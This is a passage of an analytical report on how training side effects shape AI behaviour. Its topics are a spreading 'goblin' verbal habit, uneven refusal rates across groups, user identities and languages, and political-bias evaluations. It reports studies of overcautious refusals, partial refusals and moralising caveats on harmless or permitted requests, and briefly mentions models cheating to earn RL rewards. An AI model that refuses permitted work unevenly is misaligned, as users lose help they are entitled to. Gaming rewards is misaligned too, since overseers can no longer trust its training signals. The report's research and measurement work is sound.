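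The personality's instructions could explain some whimsy, but not why mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. Using Codex, its coding tool, the company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it unintentionally favored these words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score outputs containing them higher.

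The remaining third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose in nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 5% with the prompt, it might rise from 0.01% to 0.05% without it. The company concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training, although it had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt.

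### How reused outputs feed a habit back

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as example answers or preference data for later training. OpenAI describes the resulting loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The model then uses the word more often, some of its outputs become example answers, and training on them makes the word more common still. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5.

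Suppose each new model in such a loop starts with exactly the framing habits of the last one, and the developer optimises it with the same reward gap of 0.405 and β = 1. Under the formula for the optimisation step, the odds of putting the fine first then grow by a factor of 1.5 with each new model.

| Rounds of training | Fine first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |

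Five rounds with β = 1 have the same effect as a single round with β = 0.2. In real training, the preference would grow more slowly if only some of the examples came from the earlier model, or if the developer changed the reward between rounds.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

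### Controlled tests of the spread

OpenAI observed the spread during ordinary training, where several causes acted at once. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested a similar case under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They trained small Llama and Qwen models to mention goblins, each under one of 15 background instructions, then counted goblin mentions under the other instructions. They did the same for three other habits, including sycophancy, for a total of 120 trained models.

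The habits spread further when the training instruction put the model in an internal state close to its default one. The goblin habit appeared almost everywhere when the model learned it under "You are a helpful assistant". Across the instructions, distance from the default state correlated with how confined the habit stayed, with an average correlation of 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model.

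Earlier training also affected the spread. When a model learned about goblins under a playful instruction, it mentioned them at a rate about 62 percentage points higher under that instruction than under the others. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test, but first used general web text to train the model to respond to the playful instruction as it would by default. The difference fell from about 62 points to 51 for goblins, and from 26 to about 6 for sycophancy.

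In another result, the difference for goblins fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points when the researchers trained the habit twice, first without any special instruction and then with one. This looks more dramatic but is less informative, because the first round alone could have taught the model to mention goblins everywhere.

Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with example answers, whereas OpenAI's models first learned it from a reward. In their experiment, most of the goblins also appeared only under the playful instruction, so later training and reused outputs may explain much of the wider spread at OpenAI.

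To limit such spread, Zhao and colleagues penalise changes to the model's behaviour under a reference persona. They tested this on a different problem, models that cheat to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Cheating fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every instruction they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

### From goblins to framing

Rewarding a model for caveats about legal disputes could plausibly lead it, in the same way, to add caveats to answers about organisations with no disputes. If the developer then trained the next model on those answers, removing the original reward would not remove the caveats from the training data.

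Spreading can increase a framing tilt or remove it. If caveats spread from southern unions to southern charities, the assistant would treat more subjects unevenly. But if they spread equally to every organisation, the tilt would disappear and the assistant would hedge more overall.

Goblins were also much easier to find because they are rare in ordinary answers. A jump in mentions was noticeable, and a search could locate them in the training data. OpenAI still had to judge context. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

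Most caveats are probably legitimate too, so a developer could not filter them out the same way. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that raw counts are not enough even for verbal habits, and that researchers should compare a model's text with other writing that has a similar purpose and audience. To detect a framing tilt, researchers must also compare the model's text on matched subjects, because the total number of caveats could stay the same while they moved from text about northern unions to text about southern ones.

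The cause may also be harder to establish. Wu and colleagues review research on words that language models overuse in scientific writing, such as "delve". Preference training plausibly contributes to the overuse, but the mechanism is unsettled. OpenAI identified the goblin reward because it had the training outputs and could score answers to the same task with and without the word. A developer investigating a framing tilt would need pairs of answers that differ in framing and little else.

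### Narrow training data and reward models

The goblin reward affected how the assistant behaved under other prompts. Narrow training data can also change how a reward model scores answers on other subjects. Puri and Prakash tested this with two recent Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. They trained each on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as better. They then tested the models on 799 pairs written by a different language model and covering eight subjects.

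Before this training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on medical advice, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs on the seven other subjects, including law, sports and home safety. After training on financial advice, it did so in 97%. The effect varied by subject, and the medical version scored harmful relationship advice higher in only 55% of pairs. On broader questions, such as what to do when bored, the medical version scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of pairs and the financial version in 37%.

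A standard benchmark would have shown little sign of a problem. The Llama-based model's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 to about 79 after either kind of training, which was still higher than the unaltered Qwen-based model's score.

The same harmful pairs had less effect on the underlying language models. With DPO, the Llama language model's preference for harmful answers rose from 25% to about 70%, and the Qwen model's rose from 23% to about 30%. But these figures come from the probabilities of whole answers instead of reward scores, so the comparison is approximate.

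Accidental preferences are more like the study's control, in which Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based model to favour the more polite of two sound medical answers. After this training, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs. The polite answers also tended to be less specific and more reassuring, which may partly explain that result. The gap between the scores for sound and harmful answers shrank on every subject, but the model still usually scored the sound answer higher.

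The test pairs compared sound advice with harmful advice, so they do not show whether the preference for politeness itself spread to other subjects. Testing that would require pairs on each subject that differ only in politeness. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses a related design, training reward models on one kind of preference and testing them on others, because a test on the original kind cannot show whether the learned preferences carry over.

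Most of Puri and Prakash's results come from single training runs, and both reward models come from the same developer. Puri and Prakash also did not train an assistant with the altered reward models, so it is unknown how much of the change would reach users.

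## Why refusals fall unevenly across topics and groups

Refusal training changes whether an assistant answers at all, unlike a reward for caveats, which changes how it answers. Developers write refusal rules deliberately, but an assistant may still refuse far more often for one topic or group than for another, even if no one chose that. A refusal asymmetry is a difference in the rate or kind of refusal between requests that differ only in topic, group or political side.

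### How developers train refusals

OpenAI used written rules to train refusals in its o1 and o3 reasoning models. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), each safety-related prompt belonged to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own content rules. To produce example answers, OpenAI added the rules to the prompt and had a reasoning model consult them before answering. A second model, which was also given the rules, filtered out unsafe answers. The assistant then learned to produce the remaining answers from the original prompts, without the rules. In this version of the method, reinforcement learning then rewarded the assistant for correctly complying or refusing.

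When raters prefer a refusal to a harmful reply, preference data can also teach a model to refuse. As with caveats, no rater directly compares a refusal about one group with a full answer about another.

Many services also run separate classifiers that check text going into or out of the assistant. A classifier scores text for categories such as hate or violence, and the operator sets the threshold for blocking it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial classifiers in 2024 with about five million queries. One was OpenAI's, which also filters hate speech for ChatGPT.

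### One threshold, two refusal rates

As an illustration, suppose a classifier refuses any request with a harm score above 0.5. Scores average 0.45 for requests about group A and 0.35 for requests about group B. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its average, the refusal rates are

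group A: 1 − Φ((0.5 − 0.45)/0.1) = 1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 31%

group B: 1 − Φ((0.5 − 0.35)/0.1) = 1 − Φ(1.5) ≈ 7%

The same rule applies to both groups, but the classifier refuses requests about group A more than four times as often. The size of the gap also depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

| Threshold | Group A refused | Group B refused | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 2.2 |
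| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 24 points | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.6% | 6 points | 10.8 |

Raising the threshold makes the classifier more lenient with both groups and narrows the gap between them in percentage points, but increases the ratio. The same change could therefore be described as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which measure is reported.

The arithmetic does not explain why the averages differ. Requests about group A might be more harmful, or the classifier might add 0.1 to the score of any request that names the group.

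### Where uneven scores come from

Developers may name particular groups in their rules and examples. Suppose a rule forbids demeaning jokes about any religion, but most of the example refusals involve jokes about Jews and Muslims and none involve Taoists. The assistant could learn the general rule, or learn to refuse mainly when a request names a group that appeared in the examples.

Some names for groups also appear mostly in abusive text. In HateXplain, a public collection of short posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of sentences containing neutral terms for minorities had a hate label. A classifier trained on data like these can reduce its errors by treating the term itself as a sign of hate. To see whether commercial classifiers did this, the researchers replaced terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority, without changing the rest of each sentence. The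 word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, more than twice the difference in the threshold example, but terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's classifier seemed the least biased of the five.

In the worst case, a classifier barely distinguished hateful text from harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's classifier 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and it flagged 385 of the 400.

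Because the five classifiers rely on particular words, they all often missed text that demeans people without using a slur or even naming a group. On a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate, Google's Perspective classifier missed 75% of the hateful examples and OpenAI's missed 33%. Most of the classifiers were also poor at detecting hate against disabled people.

Fixes made after public complaints could add to the unevenness. If a newspaper reports that an assistant tells offensive jokes about one nationality, the developer may quickly add examples or an instruction for that nationality. The assistant would still tell such jokes about nationalities that nobody complained about. These fixes can be very narrow, like OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins and pigeons. This cause is plausible, but none of the studies discussed here traced a refusal to a complaint.

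### Refusals by the group a request targets

Developers generally want an assistant to refuse when a user asks it to demean a group, so an assistant that refuses more often for some groups than for others protects them unequally. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured this with 800 harmful requests adapted from an existing dataset. They varied only the group named in each request, using 41 groups (five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities), which produced 32,800 prompts.

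They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. They ran Gemini twice, once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with the filter set to block only content highly likely to be unsafe. They sorted the replies into refusals, full compliance and partial refusals, which they defined as answers that carried out the request but added a disclaimer or ethical caution.

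| | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists |

The models differed on which sexual orientation they protected most, but all of them complied most often with requests about heterosexual people. Llama complied about twice as often as the other models. Gemini's filter setting had little effect on its overall mix of replies.

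The replies differed significantly between groups in 15 of the 16 combinations of model setting and attribute, all except gender in GPT-4o. With so many prompts, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Cramér's V measures the strength of the link between group and reply from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If each prompt counts as one independent reply, the published test results imply weak to moderate links, from about 0.10 for sexual orientation in Gemini with the filter off to 0.33 for gender in Llama.

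Khorramrouz and Levy also combined identities in 9,600 further prompts. When they combined two often-refused groups, as in "Mexican transgender men", the refusal rate typically fell between the two groups' separate rates. Adding a transgender identity to a less-refused nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate well above that of the nationality or religion alone. On requests that a model refused for every group, its refusals about men were longer on average than those about other genders.

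These results come from a single run of each model. The automatic sorting agreed closely with human annotators on outright refusals, but poorly on partial refusals and compliance. The study did not investigate the causes, so it cannot show whether the refusals came from a rule that names Mexicans or from an association learned from abusive text.

Refusals about pictures follow a different pattern. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images of people. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time when the person was Asian, 37% when the person was white and 35% when the person was Black. Phi-3.5-Vision refused most often for Asian people (65%) and least often for Middle Eastern people (49%). The other four models almost never refused. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), however, refusals varied more with the type of prompt than with the group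 it named.

### Refusals by the user's stated identity

An assistant may also refuse the same question more often for some users than for others. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave models a short biography of the user, followed by a question from an American, British or Australian election survey. The model had to answer on a five-point scale. The biographies covered 2,700 combinations of political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Three models refused noticeably more often for conservatives than for liberals.

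| Model | Conservative user | Ideologically neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

The refusal rates for neutral users suggest that these models do not all behave this way for the same reason. Llama 3.1 8B refused conservatives and neutral users at almost the same rate, and refused liberals less often. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused both liberals and conservatives more often than neutral users. Two other recent models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, refused 2.4% and 5.4% of the time overall, with no gap above five percentage points for any trait.

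Race had no consistent effect across models. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often (43% of the time), even on gun control, where it refused them 32% of the time and white users 10%. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white users most often. But declining to rate a political position is a mild kind of refusal, and some developers may prefer it. A model that declines may still give information about the same subject.

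Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether models respond differently when users state their identity than when their dialect implies it. They asked for one-sentence responses to 2,219 sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. Some prompts said that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others had no biography but phrased the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English. Compared with a stated white identity, a stated Black identity raised Gemma 3 12B's refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points, while a stated Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B never refused.

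Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety training that makes models react to explicit identity words, and argue that writing in dialect avoids this reaction. Their counts only partly support this. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete the task, 38 were explicit refusals, and the stated white identity had the most of these (15). The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which could be confusion about an incomplete sentence. There were 630 evasions when a biography stated a Black identity, 116 for African American Vernacular English, and 95 for standard English with no biography. Singaporean English, with 16, was the only dialect below that baseline. The biographies seem to have caused most of the increase, by different amounts for different identities.

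Older evidence suggests that identity often affects refusals less than the task or the model does. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to judge texts from the point of view of a person from one of 15 groups, which is not quite the same as telling the model who the user is. On average, the models refused 15% of the time when rating offensiveness, 6% when rating politeness and 1% when judging whether one sentence followed from another. On offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests, while the much later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The two personas with the most refusals were a Black person (14.7%) and a white person (12.3%), so mentioning race at all may have mattered more than which race was mentioned.

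Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas and that this effect shrinks as models become more capable. But Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models, and the results for Claude Haiku 5.5 show that a stated identity can still matter in a 2026 model.

### Refusals by language

Models can refuse too little, too much, or both in a language with few examples in safety training. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests 88% of the time in languages with plenty of training text, 79% in those with a moderate amount and 44% in those with little. The models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests in nearly all the languages, so the models apparently detected harm in the languages with little training text but often failed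 to refuse.

For harmless requests, the gap can be reversed. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 2 models wrongly refused such requests more often in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French, and suggests that uneven safety training is the reason.

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences in English and in a Swahili translation. A typical one began "A [group] is known for". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones, while Gemini refused none in either language. About three-fifths of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The study reports refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These match 30, 20 and 15 of the 169 refusals, so they are probably shares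 of all refusals rather than rates for each group.

Zhang and colleagues regard all 169 refusals as mistakes because the prompts were neutral. That is debatable, since completing "A Black person is known for" practically requires a generalisation, and their own judging model detected stereotypes in 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions. Google's translation software made errors, including an invented word for "Sikh", so some of the Swahili prompts may not have clearly named the group. Even so, GPT-5.2 refused none of the Swahili prompts, which suggests that it was reacting largely to English words.

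### Can unequal protection be justified?

A developer might protect some groups more strictly on purpose. Demeaning text may be more dangerous for people who already face frequent harassment, and a stereotype can do more damage when employers or landlords act on it. This fits the definition of hate speech that Hartmann and colleagues use, which is discrimination that leads to its targets being denied equal opportunities and rights. The same joke could then carry more risk about Mexicans than about Canadians, and a developer with limited time could reasonably start by protecting the group at greater risk.

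This argument can justify a stricter rule without justifying every difference the rule causes. In the threshold example, suppose requests about group A really are riskier, but only enough to explain half of the 0.10 difference in average scores. An accurate classifier would give these requests an average score of 0.40 and refuse 16% of them instead of 31%. About nine points of the 24-point gap in refusal rates would then reflect real risk, and the other 15 would come from classifier error.

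The argument also doesn't cover refusals of harmless requests. The classifiers that Hartmann and colleagues tested often flagged reclaimed slurs, plain descriptions and replies to hate speech. In a hand-checked sample of texts that Microsoft's classifier had wrongly flagged, 27% were neutral sentences that seemed to have been flagged because they contained an identity term. Members of a protected group are probably among the people most likely to write such sentences, so these errors can burden the people the rule is meant to help.

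Differences in how much abuse could harm its targets cannot explain why refusals depend on who is asking. A conservative and a liberal who ask an assistant the same survey question pose the same risk, if any. There is also no obvious reason why abuse would be less harmful in a language with little training text.

The groups with high refusal rates also differed between models, more than we would expect if real differences in risk explained the refusals. All three models had high rates for Jews, Muslims and Mexicans, but the other nationalities with high rates were Chinese and Iranians for GPT-4o, Ethiopians and Congolese for Llama, and Ethiopians, Turks and Indians for Gemini. The developers may have weighed the risks differently, but quirks of the training data seem a likelier explanation.

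Khorramrouz and Levy recommend that safety training judge a request by its content and intent instead of relying on demographic identifiers. This may go too far, because the target can affect how harmful a text is. But developers can take the target into account and still close much of the gap. They can train an assistant to also refuse to demean Canadians and Taoists, which would deprive few users of anything valuable, and to answer more harmless requests.

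### From refusals to safe completions

Refusal training can make an assistant react to how a request sounds instead of what an answer would reveal. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

OpenAI introduced an alternative, called safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The assistant learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI also changed its rules so that the assistant no longer refuses every request for advice that resembles wrongdoing, but withholds whatever would make a harmful act meaningfully easier. For example, it may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. It still refuses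 if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift across recent research, from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness, h, and another its safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe refusal gets little reward on its own but can score well if it offers useful alternatives.

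To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completions and the other using refusals. External reviewers compared them on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%, with the rest tied. In automatic grading, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests, but its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

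Safe completion should reduce the uneven treatment that results when one word causes a whole request to be treated as forbidden. But both reward models take the prompt as input along with the answer, so a group's name can still affect the scores. Suppose one user asks how the Northern Farmers' Union organised an illegal road blockade, and another asks about an identical blockade by the Southern Farmers' Union. The assistant could give each user a full account or a general overview. The safety model might score the full account lower for the southern union because its training examples more often linked southern groups with violence.

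| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety (north) | Reward (north) | Safety (south) | Reward (south) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| General overview | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The full account gets a higher reward for the northern union, and the overview gets a higher reward for the southern one. Training would therefore encourage the assistant to answer one user fully and the other vaguely without refusing either, so the asymmetry would appear in the wording of its answers and no longer in the refusal rate.

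Whether this happens in practice is unclear. Yuan and colleagues break down their main results by the user's intent and by type of harm, which would not reveal differences between groups. OpenAI could find out by giving both of its experimental models the same matched requests and comparing average helpfulness and refusal rates across groups. Its four-point helpfulness scale would suit this because it distinguishes between a bare refusal, general safety advice, partial help and a full answer.

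Outside researchers would find the comparison harder because partial help is more difficult to classify than a refusal. The two people who labeled 500 replies for Khorramrouz and Levy agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals.

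## How uneven refusals and caveats slant what users read

Uneven refusals can slant what people read about two groups even if every answer they receive is fair. Suppose users ask an assistant for 100 critical essays about group A and 100 about group B. It refuses 31% of the requests about group A and 7% of those about group B, the same rates that a single threshold produced in the earlier classifier example. Users receive 69 essays about group A and 93 about group B, so 57% of the criticism they read is about group B, an imbalance nobody could detect by reading one essay.

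### What refusals remove

If users ask about both groups equally often, and q_A and q_B are the refusal rates, then

share of criticism about group B = (1 − q_B) / ((1 − q_A) + (1 − q_B))

This formula depends on how many requests the assistant answers, so it can give a different impression than comparing refusal rates does. The table applies it to the three thresholds from the earlier example.

| Threshold | Ratio of refusal rates (A to B) | Essays about A | Essays about B | Share about B |
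|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 31 | 69 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 69 | 93 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 10.8 | 93 | 99 | 52% |

At the most lenient threshold, the assistant refuses requests about group A almost 11 times as often as requests about the other group, but it refuses so few requests overall that users read nearly equal amounts of criticism of each. When both refusal rates are small, even a large ratio between them has little effect on what users read.

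Refusals also change which essays get through. Suppose requests about the two groups are equally harsh, but the classifier adds 0.1 to the score of any request that names group A. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block every request about group A that would otherwise score above 0.4. Not counting the extra 0.1, the requests that pass would average 0.30 for group A and 0.34 for group B. Users would read fewer critical essays about group A, and those essays would be milder.

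If every refused user rewords the request once, and the new version is as likely to be refused as the original, the share of criticism about group B falls from 57% to 52%. Rewording would help less if the classifier reacts to the group's name, because the user can hardly leave the name out.

In April 2023, Brookings confirmed a Twitter user's claim that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about former President Trump (*The politics of AI*). By early May, ChatGPT would write the Trump poem too. One prompt is weak evidence about refusal rates, but an auditor who discarded refusals and scored only finished poems in April would have missed the difference, because there was no Trump poem to compare.

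### Slant within a single answer

Partial refusals, caveats and unequal depth can have a similar effect within an answer. Suppose one user asks for the strongest case against a northern farmers' union, and another asks for the same against a southern one. The first answer makes five criticisms in 300 words. The second makes two criticisms in 100 words, then spends 200 words explaining that unions differ and most members are honest. A count of refusals would show no difference between the two, although the first user got much more of what they asked for.

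A caveat usually protects the subject of a critical essay, but it weakens the praise in a favourable one. An examiner who only counted caveats could therefore find twice as many in answers about the southern union and still not know which union benefited. The examiner could find out by asking for both praise and criticism of each union.

### Fifty pairs of political subjects

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test for such differences in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. They chose 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and right of American politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each subject, they asked models to explain how good, bad, right or wrong it was. They used five wordings, including "Argue that..."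 and one that told the model not to hold back, which gave 1,000 pairs of prompts.

A language model then judged the answers with the help of a list of 38 techniques in seven categories.

| Category | Example of a difference between two answers |
|---|---|
| Information selection | One covers a policy's costs, the other its benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | One opens with a failure, the other buries it mid-paragraph |
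| Linguistic manipulation | One side "states" things, the other "claims" them |
| Agency and causality | One blames a failure on character, the other on circumstances |
| Sourcing and authority | One cites a "respected analyst", the other a "partisan blogger" |
| Rhetorical deflection | One answers a criticism, the other points to an opponent's similar fault |
| Epistemic double standards | One demands strong evidence for a claim, the other accepts it at face value |

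The word "manipulation" need not imply any intent here.

The judge scored each model on sentiment consistency and helpfulness consistency. For sentiment consistency, it compared the rhetoric of the two answers in each pair and recorded no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For helpfulness consistency, it rated each answer on its own as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Refusals, multiple caveats, moralising and a lack of specific evidence lowered this score.

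Scoring symmetry and helpfulness separately keeps a model from doing well on both through a simple shortcut. A model that answers every political question with the same cautious overview will be symmetrical but unhelpful, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user wants will be helpful but may still use different rhetoric for the two sides.

### Islam and Christianity

As an example, Phan and colleagues print GPT-5.5's answers to requests to criticise Islam and Christianity. The answer about Christianity listed ten kinds of harm, from covering up sexual abuse to resisting science, and attributed many of them to the religion itself, its teachings or its authorities. Near the end, it mentioned that Christianity had also inspired abolitionists and civil rights activists.

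The answer about Islam began with a refusal to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion". It gave five short criticisms, attributing the problems to laws in some countries, extremist movements, patriarchal interpretations and sectarian hostility. It ended by distinguishing criticism of ideas from condemnation of Muslims and offering a stronger secular critique.

The second answer is a partial refusal, since the user received some criticism but had to ask again for the rest. The reason the model gave applied to every religion, but its answer about Christianity did not follow it. A developer could defend extra care with a religion whose followers often face hostility, but the model gave a different reason. Phan and colleagues selected this pair as an illustration, so the scores over all the pairs are better evidence of how often such differences occur.

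### Scores and what they mean

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Each step toward greater bias on the judge's scale appears to lower the score by 50 percentage points, so a model with a slight bias in every pair would score 50%. GPT-5.5's score of 38.0% therefore corresponds to an average between slight and frequent bias, not to the share of its pairs that were balanced.

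The percentages also don't show which side a model favoured, although the judge recorded this for each pair. A model that favoured the left in half its pairs and the right in the other half could score the same as one that always favoured the left, even though only the second would have a consistent political tilt. Some differences would also appear by chance. Giving the judge two answers about the same subject would show how much bias it finds when there is none.

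The "helpfulness consistency" score is misleadingly named because it averages over single answers and does not measure the gap between sides. A model that fully helped the left and refused the right would score 50%, the same as a model that partially helped everyone.

Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, is an example of the cautious shortcut. Its sentiment consistency was 48.6%, higher than any model's in the table, but its helpfulness score was only 24.4%. Newer models do not always score better. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 42.6% for sentiment consistency and 86.8% for helpfulness, both higher than GPT-5.5's scores.

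The wording of the request greatly affected the scores. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% for sentiment consistency when the prompt began "Argue that", but 18.0% when it began "Tell me how". Claude Opus 4.7's helpfulness ranged from 89.6% for "Argue that" to 38.4% when the prompt told it not to hold back. A different mix of wordings could therefore change the ranking.

### Problems with the judge and the pairs

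Because GPT-5.5 was both a tested model and the judge, Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other judges. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, GPT-5.5's sentiment consistency fell from 38.0% to 26.8%, and it dropped from third to last among the six leading models that all four judges scored. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored GPT-5.5 at 41.7%, higher than GPT-5.5 scored itself, and Gemini scored itself lower than two other judges did. So there is no clear pattern of models favouring themselves, although the choice of judge evidently affects the ranking.

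All four judges might also share a political lean. They were trained on overlapping kinds of text and preference data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that politically diverse people would agree. Having left-wing and right-wing readers score a sample of the pairs would be a stronger check.

Some of the pairs are questionable. One matches systemic racism, as the left-wing subject, with rugged individualism. People on the left who talk about systemic racism oppose it, so arguing that it is good would not be praising a left-wing position. A fair model would surely treat that request differently from a request to praise individualism. Other pairs match empathy with logic, or the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes, and many readers would dispute that these are equivalent.

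Because the judge is told to look for asymmetry, it might also count a justified difference as bias, although its list includes false balance, which means giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their topics are American or Western and that they tested only single replies, not longer conversations.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Each pair covered one issue from opposing political perspectives. For example, one request might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other to argue for the Republicans'. Other tasks included persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

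Anthropic mainly measured even-handedness, meaning whether the model helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. Anthropic also measured how often the model refused and how often its answers acknowledged opposing perspectives.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
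| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In this test, too, the judge was one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave two competitors slightly higher scores than its own. On individual pairs, it agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. The comparison between companies was not quite equal because the Claude models, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

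The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. People have trouble classifying partial refusals like this, as Khorramrouz and Levy found, and models apparently do too.

Newer Claude models had similar scores. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. When Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public test themselves, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each scored 90%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Anthropic's system prompt or a different grader might explain the five-point difference for Opus 4.7.

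### OpenAI's test

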